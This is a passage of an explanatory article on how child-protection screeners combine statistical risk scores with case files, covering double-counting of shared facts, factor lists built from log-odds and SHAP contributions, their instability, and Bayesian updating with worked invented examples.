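# Do lists of contributing factors stop people double-counting what a risk score already includes?

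## Risk scores and the people who decide with them

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely an outcome is in a particular case. Doctors use such scores to judge a patient's risk of stroke, courts to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and banks to judge whether a borrower will default. In several US counties, child-protection workers use one when deciding which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Those workers also read much of the file from which the model computes the score, so they receive some facts about a family twice, in the file and as part of the score.

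Suppose a neighbor calls a county hotline about a young child left alone at night. The agency calls such a report a referral. A worker reads it the next morning, looks up the family and finds three earlier referrals. The screen also shows a risk score of 15 on a scale from 1 to 20. A model computed the score from past records, including the three earlier referrals, but it had no access to the neighbor's call.

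The worker now reasons that 15 is fairly high and there were three earlier referrals, so the danger must be greater than the score suggests. The neighbor's call might well justify going above the score, but the three referrals do not, because the 15 already reflects them. Raising the estimate because of those referrals counts them twice, an error called double-counting.

### What goes into a score and what comes out

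The example closely follows a real deployment. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial in Larimer County, Colorado, in which teams of workers could consult a risk score for some families but not others. The model that produces the score uses several hundred features (recorded facts such as a child's age or the number of past referrals). These cover demographics (without race, ethnicity or disability), the household's past involvement with child protection, and some social-services records, but not the new allegation. Past involvement supplies most of the predictive power.

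The model estimates the probability that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The developers chose removal as a stand-in for serious harm because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records. The screen shows the estimate as a score from 1 to 20. A child who scores 1 has less than a 0.5 percent chance of removal, a child who scores 15 has a 14 percent chance, and a child who scores 20 has a 48 percent chance. The family in the example therefore has about a one in seven chance of a removal, much lower than "15 out of 20" sounds.

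The Larimer screen also showed the percentage, in a corner, but the teams seem to have discussed only the 1–20 number. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found the same habit in transcripts of screening meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026). One worker there called a 12 "a very neutral number". A 20 in Douglas County stood for a 35 percent chance of removal, so the top score meant different things in the two counties.

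Percentages are also awkward for measuring how much one fact has added to a score, so statisticians use odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For the family with a 14 percent risk, the odds are 0.14/0.86, or about 0.16, and the log-odds are about −1.8. An even chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts log-odds *s* back to a probability *p*.

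CHADS2, which doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke, is simple enough to work out by hand and shows why the change of scale is useful. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces the score. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The last row below gives the published risks converted to log-odds.

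| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |
| Log-odds | −3.9 | −3.5 | −3.2 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −1.9 | −1.5 |

The first point on the score raises the risk by 0.9 percentage points and the sixth raises it by 5.7, so the same fact appears to matter far more in a sicker patient. But in log-odds, every point adds roughly 0.4.

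The Larimer model belongs to the same family, since it is a logistic regression that adds up weighted features in log-odds and turns the sum into a probability. The amount by which three earlier referrals change that sum, compared with a reference case, is the feature's contribution. But a doctor who has just added up the CHADS2 points is unlikely to forget that the total includes the earlier stroke. Ustun and Rudin count this as an advantage of simple scores, since users can override them "in an informed manner". A worker who sees only a score of 15 has much less information about what went into it.

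### Why a person keeps the decision

The most obvious reason is the content of the call, since some allegations settle whether to investigate whatever the score is. Grimon and Mills describe examples from workers' training: under state law, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even when the child has no history, and it should not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States and made the general point that, because the model leaves out the current report by design, its predictions do not fully correspond to the legal standard screeners have to apply.

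A high chance of removal does not show that an investigation would help. In the Larimer trial, access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21 percent, yet the teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills think that workers used the score as a summary of the past and focused on what had changed in the family since. If they are right, the benefit came from workers adding information the model lacked. Notes from the team discussions offer only suggestive support for this explanation.

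Agencies differ in how strongly a risk score steers the decision. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Department of Human Services (DHS) has used a screening score since 2016. A score of 18 or more sets the default to "investigate" if the household includes a child under 16, and the screener then sees a high-risk label instead of the number (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). A score of 12 or less sets the default to "dismiss" if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. Elsewhere the score is only advice. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Northampton County that gave supervisors a score alongside the standard case records and left the decision to them. Foster-care placements rose among the children at highest predicted risk, and later maltreatment referrals fell.

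Overrides, or decisions that depart from the score's recommendation, are therefore part of the design. Whether an override improves the decision depends on the reason for it. An override based on what the neighbor saw adds new information, unlike one based on the three old referrals, which the score already includes.

### Shared and private information

Information is shared if it is available to both the model and the worker, and private if only the worker has it. In the example, the three earlier referrals are shared and the content of the new report is private. Real screeners have plenty of both. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the Allegheny hotline, describes call workers who hear the caller's account and can also view the hundreds of administrative data elements that the score summarizes. In Larimer County, workers could look up nearly everything the model used.

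The line between shared and private information is not always clear, because a worker can have private information about a shared fact. The model may have only the count of three referrals, while the worker knows that one came from a parent in the middle of a custody fight. Or the neighbor's account may closely match an old referral, making the old one more significant than it was before. In both cases the worker has good reason to move away from the score. Double-counting is the narrower mistake of moving away from it because of the number of referrals itself, which the score already includes.

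Workers should still consider information the model already uses, because it helps them check a score even when it gives no reason to adjust a correct one. During the first year of the Allegheny tool, a technical fault displayed some scores incorrectly. Allegheny County DHS reports an analysis which found that screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones they were shown. Presumably, they could sense from the records that something was wrong.

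To keep those uses apart, a worker has to know which facts the model has, and many do not. The Douglas County workers had three hours of training, where trainers explained that the score came from past child-welfare referrals and public-benefits records and did not use the current referral. But in meetings that Eiermann and colleagues transcribed, some workers said they did not know which records the model used. They looked up parents' criminal records together with past referrals, called both "priors", and expected a criminal history to raise the score, although the model had no criminal-justice data. A worker who wrongly assumes that the score covers an arrest, and so sets it aside, makes the opposite error to double-counting, because the arrest is never counted. Screeners in Allegheny County were no better informed, and reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it reached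 its scores.

### A list of factors as the remedy

One proposed remedy is a factor list, which appears beside the score and shows the features that raised or lowered it in that case. For the family in the example, the list might include "three earlier referrals" with an upward arrow and a bar showing the size of the effect.

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built such a display with screeners from Larimer County. It sorts features into "risk factors" and "protective factors", the screeners' own terms. An early version listed all of the model's more than 400 features, but after complaints the designers cut the default view to ten. In a test, 13 screeners worked through 73 case analyses between them and marked the factor list as helpful in 92 percent. This is strong evidence that screeners like factor lists, but Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the lists improve decisions.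 Workers in the later Larimer trial got the score without any explanation of why it was high or low.

A factor list could prevent double-counting by showing a worker that the score already includes the earlier referrals, so she can leave them alone and spend the few minutes available on the neighbor's call. This is a reasonable argument, but the worker still has to do the hard part, which is to infer from "this raised the score" that she should not raise it again for the same reason. Nothing on the screen makes that correction for her. The Sibyl team had other purposes in mind, chiefly trust in the model and what to do when screener and score disagree.

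The same list also shows the worker the three referrals a second time, now with a red bar attached, which is a reason to doubt that it prevents double-counting. Zytek and colleagues themselves warn of availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to information that is recent or easy to recall, and they suspect that reversing the order of the list could change decisions. Screeners may also treat the length of the list as extra evidence. When Zytek and colleagues asked them what had made them trust a score, five answers cited the *number* of factors displayed ("Very few risk factors", for instance). That number comes from the same model as the score, so it doesn't independently confirm the score. These answers were about trust, however, and don't show that anyone changed an estimate.

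A factor list differs from an input list, which lists the features a model uses and is the same for every case. Cen, Siderius and colleagues propose something like an input list in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, asking that AI products come with a specification of their inputs and outputs and what these mean. The Larimer workers were roughly like people with an input list but no factor list, since they knew what went into the model but not what had driven a given score.

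To avoid double-counting, the worker most needs to know whether the model has the earlier referrals at all. An input list shows this, but not how much the referrals changed this family's score. A factor list shows how much, but only for the features it displays. If a fact is missing from the top ten, the worker cannot tell whether the model used it with little effect or never had it. The neighbor's call would be missing because the model never had it, and a minor entry in the family's file because it had little effect.

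Input lists can also include facts that don't affect the score. The Larimer developers fitted their model with LASSO, a method that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. The full set of candidate features is public, but under an agreement with the county the developers do not disclose which ones the model kept. A worker therefore can't tell from the public list whether a given fact affects the score.

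Even a feature that appears on a factor list can be hard to interpret. In one of the Sibyl examples, the display showed a child's two past referrals as lowering the score, because the average referred child had more. A worker who saw those referrals as a warning sign could find them listed among the protective factors.

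## How a list of factors that raise or lower a score is made

Software produces a factor list by comparing one case with a baseline, either a reference case or an average, and dividing the difference in log-odds among the features. It then applies display rules that determine which features the user sees and how they are worded. Developers make choices at both stages, many of which change the list but not the score.

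### Contributions in a logistic regression

The division is simplest for logistic regression, the type of model behind the Larimer County score. Its log-odds are a constant plus each feature's value times a fixed weight, the coefficient. Doing the same sum for the baseline and subtracting it removes the constant and leaves one term for each feature:

contribution = coefficient × (value in this case − value in the baseline)

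The contributions therefore add up exactly to the gap in log-odds between the case and the baseline.

In this invented example, someone has reported a family to a child-protection agency. The baseline is the average referred family, which has a predicted risk of 10 percent, or log-odds of −2.20. That average family has 0.8 earlier referrals, and the model's coefficient is 0.5 per referral. The reported family has three earlier referrals, which add 0.5 × (3 − 0.8) = 1.1 to the baseline log-odds. The table adds the other features one at a time.

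| Feature | Contribution | Log-odds so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.20 | 10% |
| Three earlier referrals | +1.1 | −1.10 | 25% |
| Sibling in care | +0.7 | −0.40 | 40% |
| Child under one | +0.4 | 0.00 | 50% |
| No referral in the past two years | −0.3 | −0.30 | 43% |
| Five small factors, 0.08 each | +0.4 | +0.10 | 53% |

As with the CHADS2 points, the same contribution changes the risk by different amounts depending on the starting risk. The three referrals add 15 percentage points at the top of the table and would add 26 at the bottom. The distortion is worst near certainty. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of automated decision models, describes two overlapping cues that support the same prediction. Removing one might cut the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so an explanation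 in probabilities would make that cue look almost irrelevant.

The baseline risk of 10 percent is the model's estimate for a family with average features, which can differ from the average risk across families. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a small example in which half the cases have log-odds of 0 and half have log-odds of 4. The average log-odds is 2, which converts to a risk of 88 percent, but the average of the two risks, 50 and 98 percent, is 74 percent.

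### Shapley values for other models

Many risk models do more than add up features. A model built from decision trees might give a sibling in care more weight if the family also has earlier referrals, so no single coefficient describes the sibling's effect. For such models, developers often use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides the gap between the baseline and the score among them.

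The calculation starts with the model's average output, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the case. It then adds the case's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected log-odds. The change can depend on which features were added earlier, so the method repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

Suppose a tree model has only two features, the referrals and the sibling. Its expected log-odds for the invented family are −2.2 given neither fact, −1.4 given the referrals alone, −1.8 given the sibling alone and −0.4 given both.

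| Order | Referrals add | Sibling adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals first | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Sibling first | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| Average | +1.1 | +0.7 | +1.8 |

The parts add up because every order starts at the baseline and ends at the score, so each row has the same total, and so does the average of the rows. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) discusses an older method for tree models whose contributions also add up. Because that method doesn't average over all the orders, a feature's contribution can shrink when the model is changed to make the feature matter more. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive contributions that avoid this problem, match the model's output and assign zero to a missing feature.

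In a logistic regression, the order in which features are revealed makes no difference. Revealing a feature replaces its average value with its actual one, whatever came before, so if the features are independent, SHAP gives the same formula as above, the coefficient times the distance from the average. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a similar result for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each outcome group. In that classifier, a feature's usual log-odds contribution and its Shapley value differ only by an amount that is the same for every person. That amount can vary between features, so the two methods could still rank the factors differently on one person's list.

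Nine features can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so for larger models the software samples the orders or exploits the model's structure. SHAP can divide up either the model's probability or its log-odds, but only dividing the log-odds gives contributions in the sense used here.

The listed contributions can add up to the score even when the model itself is not additive. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* tested how well a sum of separate effects could reproduce a model's outputs when parts of the input were missing. On a test of reasoning about short texts, the sum typically accounted for only a third of the variation in log-odds. Subtracting two listed contributions from such a model's score therefore won't reliably give the score the family would have had without those two facts.

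### How correlated features share credit

At each step, the method must fill in values for the features it has not yet revealed. One convention draws these values from the whole population, while another draws them only from cases that match on the features already revealed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two conventions give the same result only when the features are independent. Child-protection records are unlikely to meet that condition, since a child whose family has many referrals is probably also more likely to have a sibling in care.

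*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that both conventions cause problems. Drawing values from the whole population can create impossible records, such as a newborn with ten years of referrals. The model wasn't trained on such cases, but its output for them still affects the explanation. Drawing values only from similar cases avoids this, but it can credit a feature that has no effect on the score if that feature helps predict one that does. A worker could then see a fact on the factor list that the model doesn't use.

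Adding a duplicate feature changes how the contributions are shared. Suppose the developers of the two-feature tree model add a third feature, the number of earlier case files, which always equals the number of earlier referrals. When values are drawn from similar cases, whichever duplicate comes first in an order gets all the credit and the other gets none. Following the algebra in Kumar and colleagues, the contribution of the referrals drops from 1.1 to 0.5, the case files get 0.5, and the sibling rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The total is still 1.8, but the user now sees two factors about the family's past instead of one, and each looks weaker than the sibling, which used to rank second.

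For the same reason, a contribution does not measure how much lower the score would be without the fact. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records in which late payments, recent credit applications and heavy card use were all signs of the same financial stress. Among declined applicants, information about card use and other revolving credit added 0.43 in log-odds on average when they averaged over every order in which the information in the record could be added, but only 0.19 when it was added last.

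### From contributions to a short list

Nine contributions would fit on a screen, but the hundreds in a model like Larimer County's would not. The simplest way to shorten the list is a display threshold, the smallest contribution that gets a feature onto it. With a threshold of 0.25, the invented family's screen might read:

**Score: 53%**
Raises the score: three earlier referrals; sibling in care; child under one
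Lowers the score: no referral in the past two years

The list leaves out the five small factors. A user who knew the baseline and the size of each listed factor, and added them up, would get log-odds of −0.30, or 43 percent. That is ten points below the actual score of 53 percent, so someone who trusted the list might conclude that the score was too high. But the five missing factors together add as much as the child's age, which is listed.

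The right threshold for listing a factor is not obvious. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) describes a display based on "weight of evidence", a log-odds measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularized. For cases with many features, the paper suggests showing only those above a threshold, and it cites Good's rule of thumb of 2. A contribution of 2 multiplies the odds by about seven. None of the invented family's factors is close to that, so the list would be empty even though the score is more than five times the baseline risk.

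Another common rule is to show a fixed number of factors, as the Sibyl screen for Larimer County did with its default of ten. A top-three list for the invented family would contain only factors that raise the score. Some charts combine the remaining factors into one line. In *Healthcare-Based Multimodal Recovery Prediction for the Warfighter*, charts of what drives predicted recovery times after surgery show nine features and group the other 154 together. Those charts describe the model as a whole, but the same method would work for a single case. A line reading "five other factors: +0.4" would bring the invented family's total back to 53 percent.

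Developers can also choose the listed features as a set. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) describes a method for doing this. For a case that the model classifies as positive, such as high-risk, the method looks for a set of limited size that gives the highest expected prediction when all other features are missing. It fills in the missing features from similar cases, so it would partly allow for small factors that usually go along with three earlier referrals. But because it looks for the highest prediction, it is unlikely to pick anything that lowers the score.

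#### Grouping

If the five small factors all came from public-benefits records, the developers could show them as one entry, "public-benefits history", with a contribution of 0.4. That entry would pass the threshold of 0.25, and the listed factors would again add up to 53 percent. Sudjianto and Burakov group a credit limit, the balance and the share of the limit in use because any two of them determine the third. Grouping loses detail, because a large contribution from a group doesn't show which of its fields produced it. A group can also hide two large contributions that cancel each other out.

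Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave ten machine-learning practitioners a tool that could show either groups of features or single features, for a model that sorted news articles by topic. The participants had no strong preference and kept switching between the two.

#### Sizes and wording

Arrows without sizes are easy to read, but they show the invented family's referral history, which triples the odds, the same way as the child's age, which raises them by half. Showing sizes requires choosing a unit. *A hierarchical expert-guided machine learning framework for clinical decision support systems* (Farzaneh, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) uses percentage points for a model of recovery after traumatic brain injury. For one patient, bleeding in two regions of the brain adds 1.84 percentage points to the risk of a poor outcome. In this unit, the same finding can add quite different amounts for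 different patients. Pressure on one of the brain's fluid-filled chambers adds about 4 to 6.6 points, depending on the patient's other risk factors.

Another option is to show each factor's share of the total. Ben M'Barek, Jauvion and colleagues (2023) propose this in *DeepCTG® 1.0* for a logistic regression that detects oxygen shortage in babies during labor. They also propose a variant that counts only the features that raise the risk. Under that variant, the invented family's referrals would account for 42 percent of everything that raised its score. A hurried reader could easily mistake the 42 percent for the family's risk. A family whose contributions were all a tenth as large would also get 42 percent.

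Even experts can misread the wording of a factor list. The display by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues sorts and colors features by whether they count for or against a prediction, and labels along the axis describe how strong the evidence is. Some of the ten practitioners still confused a negative contribution with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. Seven of the ten struggled with base rates in the tutorial, and most ignored or misused them. The group was small, but its members worked with machine learning for a living, and a caseworker may find the idea of a baseline even harder.

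### The same score with a different list

Suppose the agency changes the baseline for the invented family from the average referred family to families with long histories, who average four earlier referrals and are otherwise the same. The baseline risk rises to about 35 percent, and the three referrals now contribute 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5. The family and the model have not changed, so the score is still 53 percent, but the list now shows the referrals as lowering the score instead of raising it.

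| Baseline and threshold | Shown as raising the score | Shown as lowering the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average referred family, 0.25 | Three earlier referrals; sibling in care; child under one | No referral in two years | 53% |
| Average referred family, 0.35 | Three earlier referrals; sibling in care; child under one | (none) | 53% |
| Average referred family, 0.5 | Three earlier referrals; sibling in care | (none) | 53% |
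| Families with long histories, 0.25 | Sibling in care; child under one | Three earlier referrals; no referral in two years | 53% |

US lenders must give declined applicants either the specific reasons or notice of their right to ask for them. One way to find the reasons is to compare the applicant with a baseline group of people who narrowly passed. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit data, changing the baseline from a broad sample of such people to those most similar to the applicant changed the leading factor for 32 percent of declined applicants. Errors in the fitted model mattered much less. With the same baseline, the fitted model and the true risk formula gave the same leading factor 93 percent of the time.

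Sudjianto and Burakov describe an applicant who had a recent, serious late payment and was using 53 percent of the available credit. They compared the applicant with a broad group and a more similar one. The broad group also used 53 percent on average, so credit use contributed almost nothing (−0.07) and late payments contributed 1.87. Everyone in the more similar group had paid late at some point, but they used only 27 percent of their credit. Against them, credit use became the leading factor at 1.14 and late payments fell to 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large, and it isn't typical. Each list correctly explains how the applicant differs from the group used for comparison.

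The way developers record a fact can also affect the list. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives an example from US census data in which sorting people into age bands lowered the rank of age in one person's explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to similar inputs. Changing how age was recorded shifted SHAP's contribution for age 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's, perhaps partly because SHAP contributions have to absorb any change in the model's output. But LIME's rankings differed more between two runs on unchanged data than between the two ways of recording age.

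Different methods also rank the same factors differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They conclude that every method makes assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The most useful item to show a caseworker on screen is probably the baseline, in words such as "compared with the average referred family".

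### What a user can wrongly infer

A model can use a feature that isn't on the list, though readers can easily assume it didn't. The five small factors are one example, but even the most important feature in a model can be left off. A family with one earlier referral is close to the average of 0.8, so its referrals contribute only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 and fall below the threshold. The model still used them exactly as it did for the family with three. A worker who concludes from the list that the score ignores past referrals might then raise the estimate because of the one referral.

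Users may also mistake a listed factor for a cause. A contribution describes how the model's output differs from the baseline, and a model can predict well from facts that accompany the outcome without causing it. The mistake is especially tempting when people hope to intervene. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review of tools that predict complications such as low blood pressure under anesthesia, praises SHAP for turning a probability into "specific, modifiable targets", such as the dose of a drug. It also warns that these targets are starting points for a doctor's reasoning and that nobody has yet shown that acting on them helps patients.

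A factor's contribution doesn't reliably show how changing that factor would change the score. Kumar and colleagues construct a model whose output peaks when its single feature equals 1. For a person at the peak, any change to the feature lowers the score, even though its large positive contribution suggests that increasing it would raise the score further.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that a feature can contribute a lot to a prediction without affecting the decision based on it. Suppose the agency investigates every family with a score above 40 percent. If the invented family's child were of average age, the score would be 43 percent and the agency would still investigate. Without the contribution from the sibling in care, the score would be about 35 percent and the agency would not investigate. The factor list shows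 both factors in the same column and doesn't mark which one changes the decision.

Readers can make another mistake with factors that lower the score, because "lowers the score" sounds like "protects the child". When the invented family is compared with families with long histories, its three earlier referrals lower its score only because those families have four. The Sibyl screen listed a child's two referrals under "protective factors" for the same reason.

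Sometimes a feature affects the score because it stands in for something else. Farzaneh and colleagues used data from 831 patients with brain injuries, and in their model active substance abuse lowered the predicted risk of a poor outcome by 1.4 percentage points on average and by up to 4.2. Doctors don't consider substance abuse protective after a head injury. Patients with that history tended to be younger, and the researchers suspect that the feature was partly a marker of age and type of injury. They also suggest that these patients may have received more intensive care. If so, a hospital that relied on the low score might give similar patients less care, and so remove the reason for the good outcomes. The researchers dropped the feature along with two others that contradicted medical knowledge, and the model predicted about as well without them.

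### How stable the listed factors are

A factor list can only be as stable as the model behind it. Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022), in *Why predicting risk can't identify 'risk factors'*, tested the stability of models built with LASSO, the method that the Larimer County developers used to drop weak predictors. They trained 457 models to predict nine medical outcomes over the following year, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis. The data came from seven large databases of health records and insurance claims in the United States, Germany and Japan. For each outcome, they varied the database, the definition of the patient group and the definition of the outcome, which produced about 50 models predicting the same outcome.

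The models contained very different variables. The smallest had two and the largest had 1,436. Markus and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that every model contains the same variables and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The highest value across the nine outcomes was 0.18. Agreement was higher among the 10 or 25 variables with the largest coefficients, but it reached only 0.44. The choice of database made the most difference. For heart attack and the more common type of stroke, models from the same database had similar top 10 variables even when the definitions changed, while models from different databases had little in common. For two rare nerve and brain disorders, there was hardly any overlap even within one database.

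The direction of an effect was no more reliable. Markus and colleagues checked every variable that appeared in at least three models for the same outcome. Depending on the outcome, only 27 to 54 percent of these variables had the same sign in every model. The rest raised the predicted risk in some models and lowered it in others.

The models' accuracy varied much less, and they ranked patients by risk almost as well in other databases as in the ones they were developed on. Markus and colleagues attribute the contrast to correlated variables. A diagnosis, the test that confirmed it and the drug that treats it tend to appear together in a patient's record, so a model can drop one and lose very little accuracy because another takes its place. The coefficients of the remaining variables then change, sometimes enough to reverse their sign.

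The study is limited as evidence about factor lists because it compares the coefficients of whole models, not the contributions in a single case, and covers only LASSO. The databases also differ in their patients and in what they record, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between populations. Markus and colleagues did not test retraining a model on a slightly different sample from the same source, which is closer to what a county does when it updates its own tool.

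Two smaller studies suggest instability remains even then. *A nomogram for predicting the risk of persistent coronary artery aneurysms*, a study of children with Kawasaki disease, ran LASSO on 1,000 random resamples of one dataset. LASSO selected one heart measurement in every run and the child's age in 98 percent of runs, but it selected several blood tests in only a little over half. Farzaneh and colleagues retrained their brain-injury model on resampled patients, and 21 of the 62 candidate variables showed a consistent pattern of contributions. Some of the variables they rejected, such as creatinine (a measure of kidney function), had been among the largest contributors.

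Developers partly decide how many factors a model contains. Fridgeirsson (2024) compared 840 models that predict harmful events in patients starting drug treatment for depression. One alternative to LASSO kept about 8 percent as many variables as LASSO did, and its AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk, was 2.5 percentage points lower. A team could reasonably choose either method, and its users would see quite different lists depending on the choice.

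The main trouble for a worker trying not to count anything twice is that a score can reflect a fact the model never used. Suppose the developers retrain the model that scored the invented family, and LASSO keeps the number of past investigations but drops the number of earlier referrals. The two counts are closely correlated, so the score hardly changes, but the factor list now includes investigations and not referrals. The worker looks for the family's three referrals, doesn't find them, and raises the estimate, even though the score already reflected most of the information they provide about the family.

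## How a factor comes to be counted twice, and what it costs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much a worker should adjust a score for what she knows.

### Adding a new report to a score

The invented family has a score of 53 percent, or +0.10 in log-odds. Suppose a neighbor now calls to say that the family left a young child alone at night. The worker has to add this private information herself:

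odds after the call = odds from the score × (chance of such a call if the agency later removes the child ÷ chance of such a call if it does not)

Suppose that, among families with this family's record, the agency gets a call like this for 25 percent of the children it later removes and 10 percent of the children it doesn't. The ratio of these two chances, called the likelihood ratio, is 2.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.9. Adding this to the earlier log-odds of 0.10 gives a new estimate of 1.0, which converts to 73 percent.

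The same formula shows why the three earlier referrals add nothing. Every family with this record has three earlier referrals, whether or not a removal follows. The chance of finding them in the record is therefore 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The same goes for every other fact in the record, provided the model's estimate is right for families like this one.

The figures of 25 and 10 percent are for all referred families, but the formula requires the figures for families with this particular record. The two sets of figures are the same if the call is independent of the model's inputs given the outcome. This means that a long record makes such a call no more likely than a short one does, both among children the agency later removes and among those it does not.

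Information that only the judge has often overlaps with what the risk score already includes. *Man and machine* (2026), a framework for studying judges who use risk scores, gives a gang tattoo as an example of something a judge can see and the algorithm can't. But people with gang tattoos probably tend to have long arrest records, which the algorithm does use, so the score may already reflect part of what the tattoo suggests.

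The neighbor's call could have the same problem. Perhaps this neighbor also made the three earlier reports and calls the agency about everything. Among families with such a neighbor, the agency might get a call like this about 40 percent of the children it later removes and 25 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is only 1.6, so the call should add 0.47, and the correct estimate is 64 percent. A worker who adds the full 0.9 counts part of the old referrals twice, even without having looked at them.

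### Double-counting and averaging

Suppose the call really is worth +0.9, but the worker also raises her estimate because of the three referrals. They already contributed 1.1 to the score, and she adds another 1.1. Her estimate is 0.10 + 0.9 + 1.1 = 2.1, or 89 percent.

She can reach 89 percent without deliberately adjusting anything. Suppose she reads the file first and forms her own view from the referrals and the call, which together put the family 2.0 above the baseline of −2.2. She then sees the score, which puts the family 2.3 above the baseline. If she treats it as an independent second opinion, she adds both figures to the baseline and gets 2.1 again. The score seems to confirm her view, but the two agree partly because both count the same three referrals.

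Her estimate is 16 percentage points too high. A worker who never heard about the call and left the score at 53 percent would be 20 points too low. In log-odds, however, double-counting the referrals is the larger error, at 1.1 compared with 0.9 for ignoring the call. If the agency reserves same-day visits for families above 80 percent, this family gets one and another family may have to wait. Factors that lower the score can also be counted twice. A worker who lowers the estimate again because the family had no referral in the past two years would estimate 67 percent instead of 73.

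Averaging a worker's own estimate with the score is a different mistake. Suppose the worker starts from the baseline of 10 percent and considers only the referrals and the call. Her estimate is −2.2 + 1.1 + 0.9 = −0.2, or 45 percent, which is low because she has left out the sibling in care, the child's age and the smaller factors. She then averages this with the score and gets −0.05, or 49 percent. The score was 53 percent before anyone knew about the call, so her final estimate is lower than the score even though the call is evidence of higher risk.

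Averaging, which some experimenters call naive advice weighting, makes sense for two rough measurements of the same thing, such as readings from two thermometers, but not for evidence that accumulates. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 percent, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1 percent. Averaging the two opinions would leave it at 6.5 percent. If both flags always came from the same mark on the same X-ray, 6.5 percent would be correct and 83.1 percent would be double-counting.

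The table shows how much weight each approach gives to each piece of evidence about the invented family.

| Approach | Three referrals | Other factors in the score | Neighbor's call | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Double-counting | 2 | 1 | 1 | 89% |
| Averaging | 1 | ½ | ½ | 49% |

Averaging gives the referrals the right weight, half through the worker's own estimate and half through the score. It has other errors, which a remedy for double-counting could make worse. Suppose a factor list convinces the averaging worker that the score already covers the referrals, so she drops them from her own estimate. Her estimate falls to 21 percent and her average with the score falls to 35 percent, which is further from 73 percent than before, even though the advice about the referrals was good.

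In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that people who merely give a model's prediction too little weight still gain from seeing it, but people who overlook that the model's evidence depends on the same facts as their own can do worse than they would without it. The 227 radiologists in their experiment seem to have made both mistakes. The AI's predictions from chest X-rays were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average.

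### Correlation neglect in the laboratory

Treating overlapping sources as independent is called correlation neglect. The best-known experiments on it don't involve risk scores. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants in Bonn, mostly students, to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and the average of A's estimate with each of the other three.

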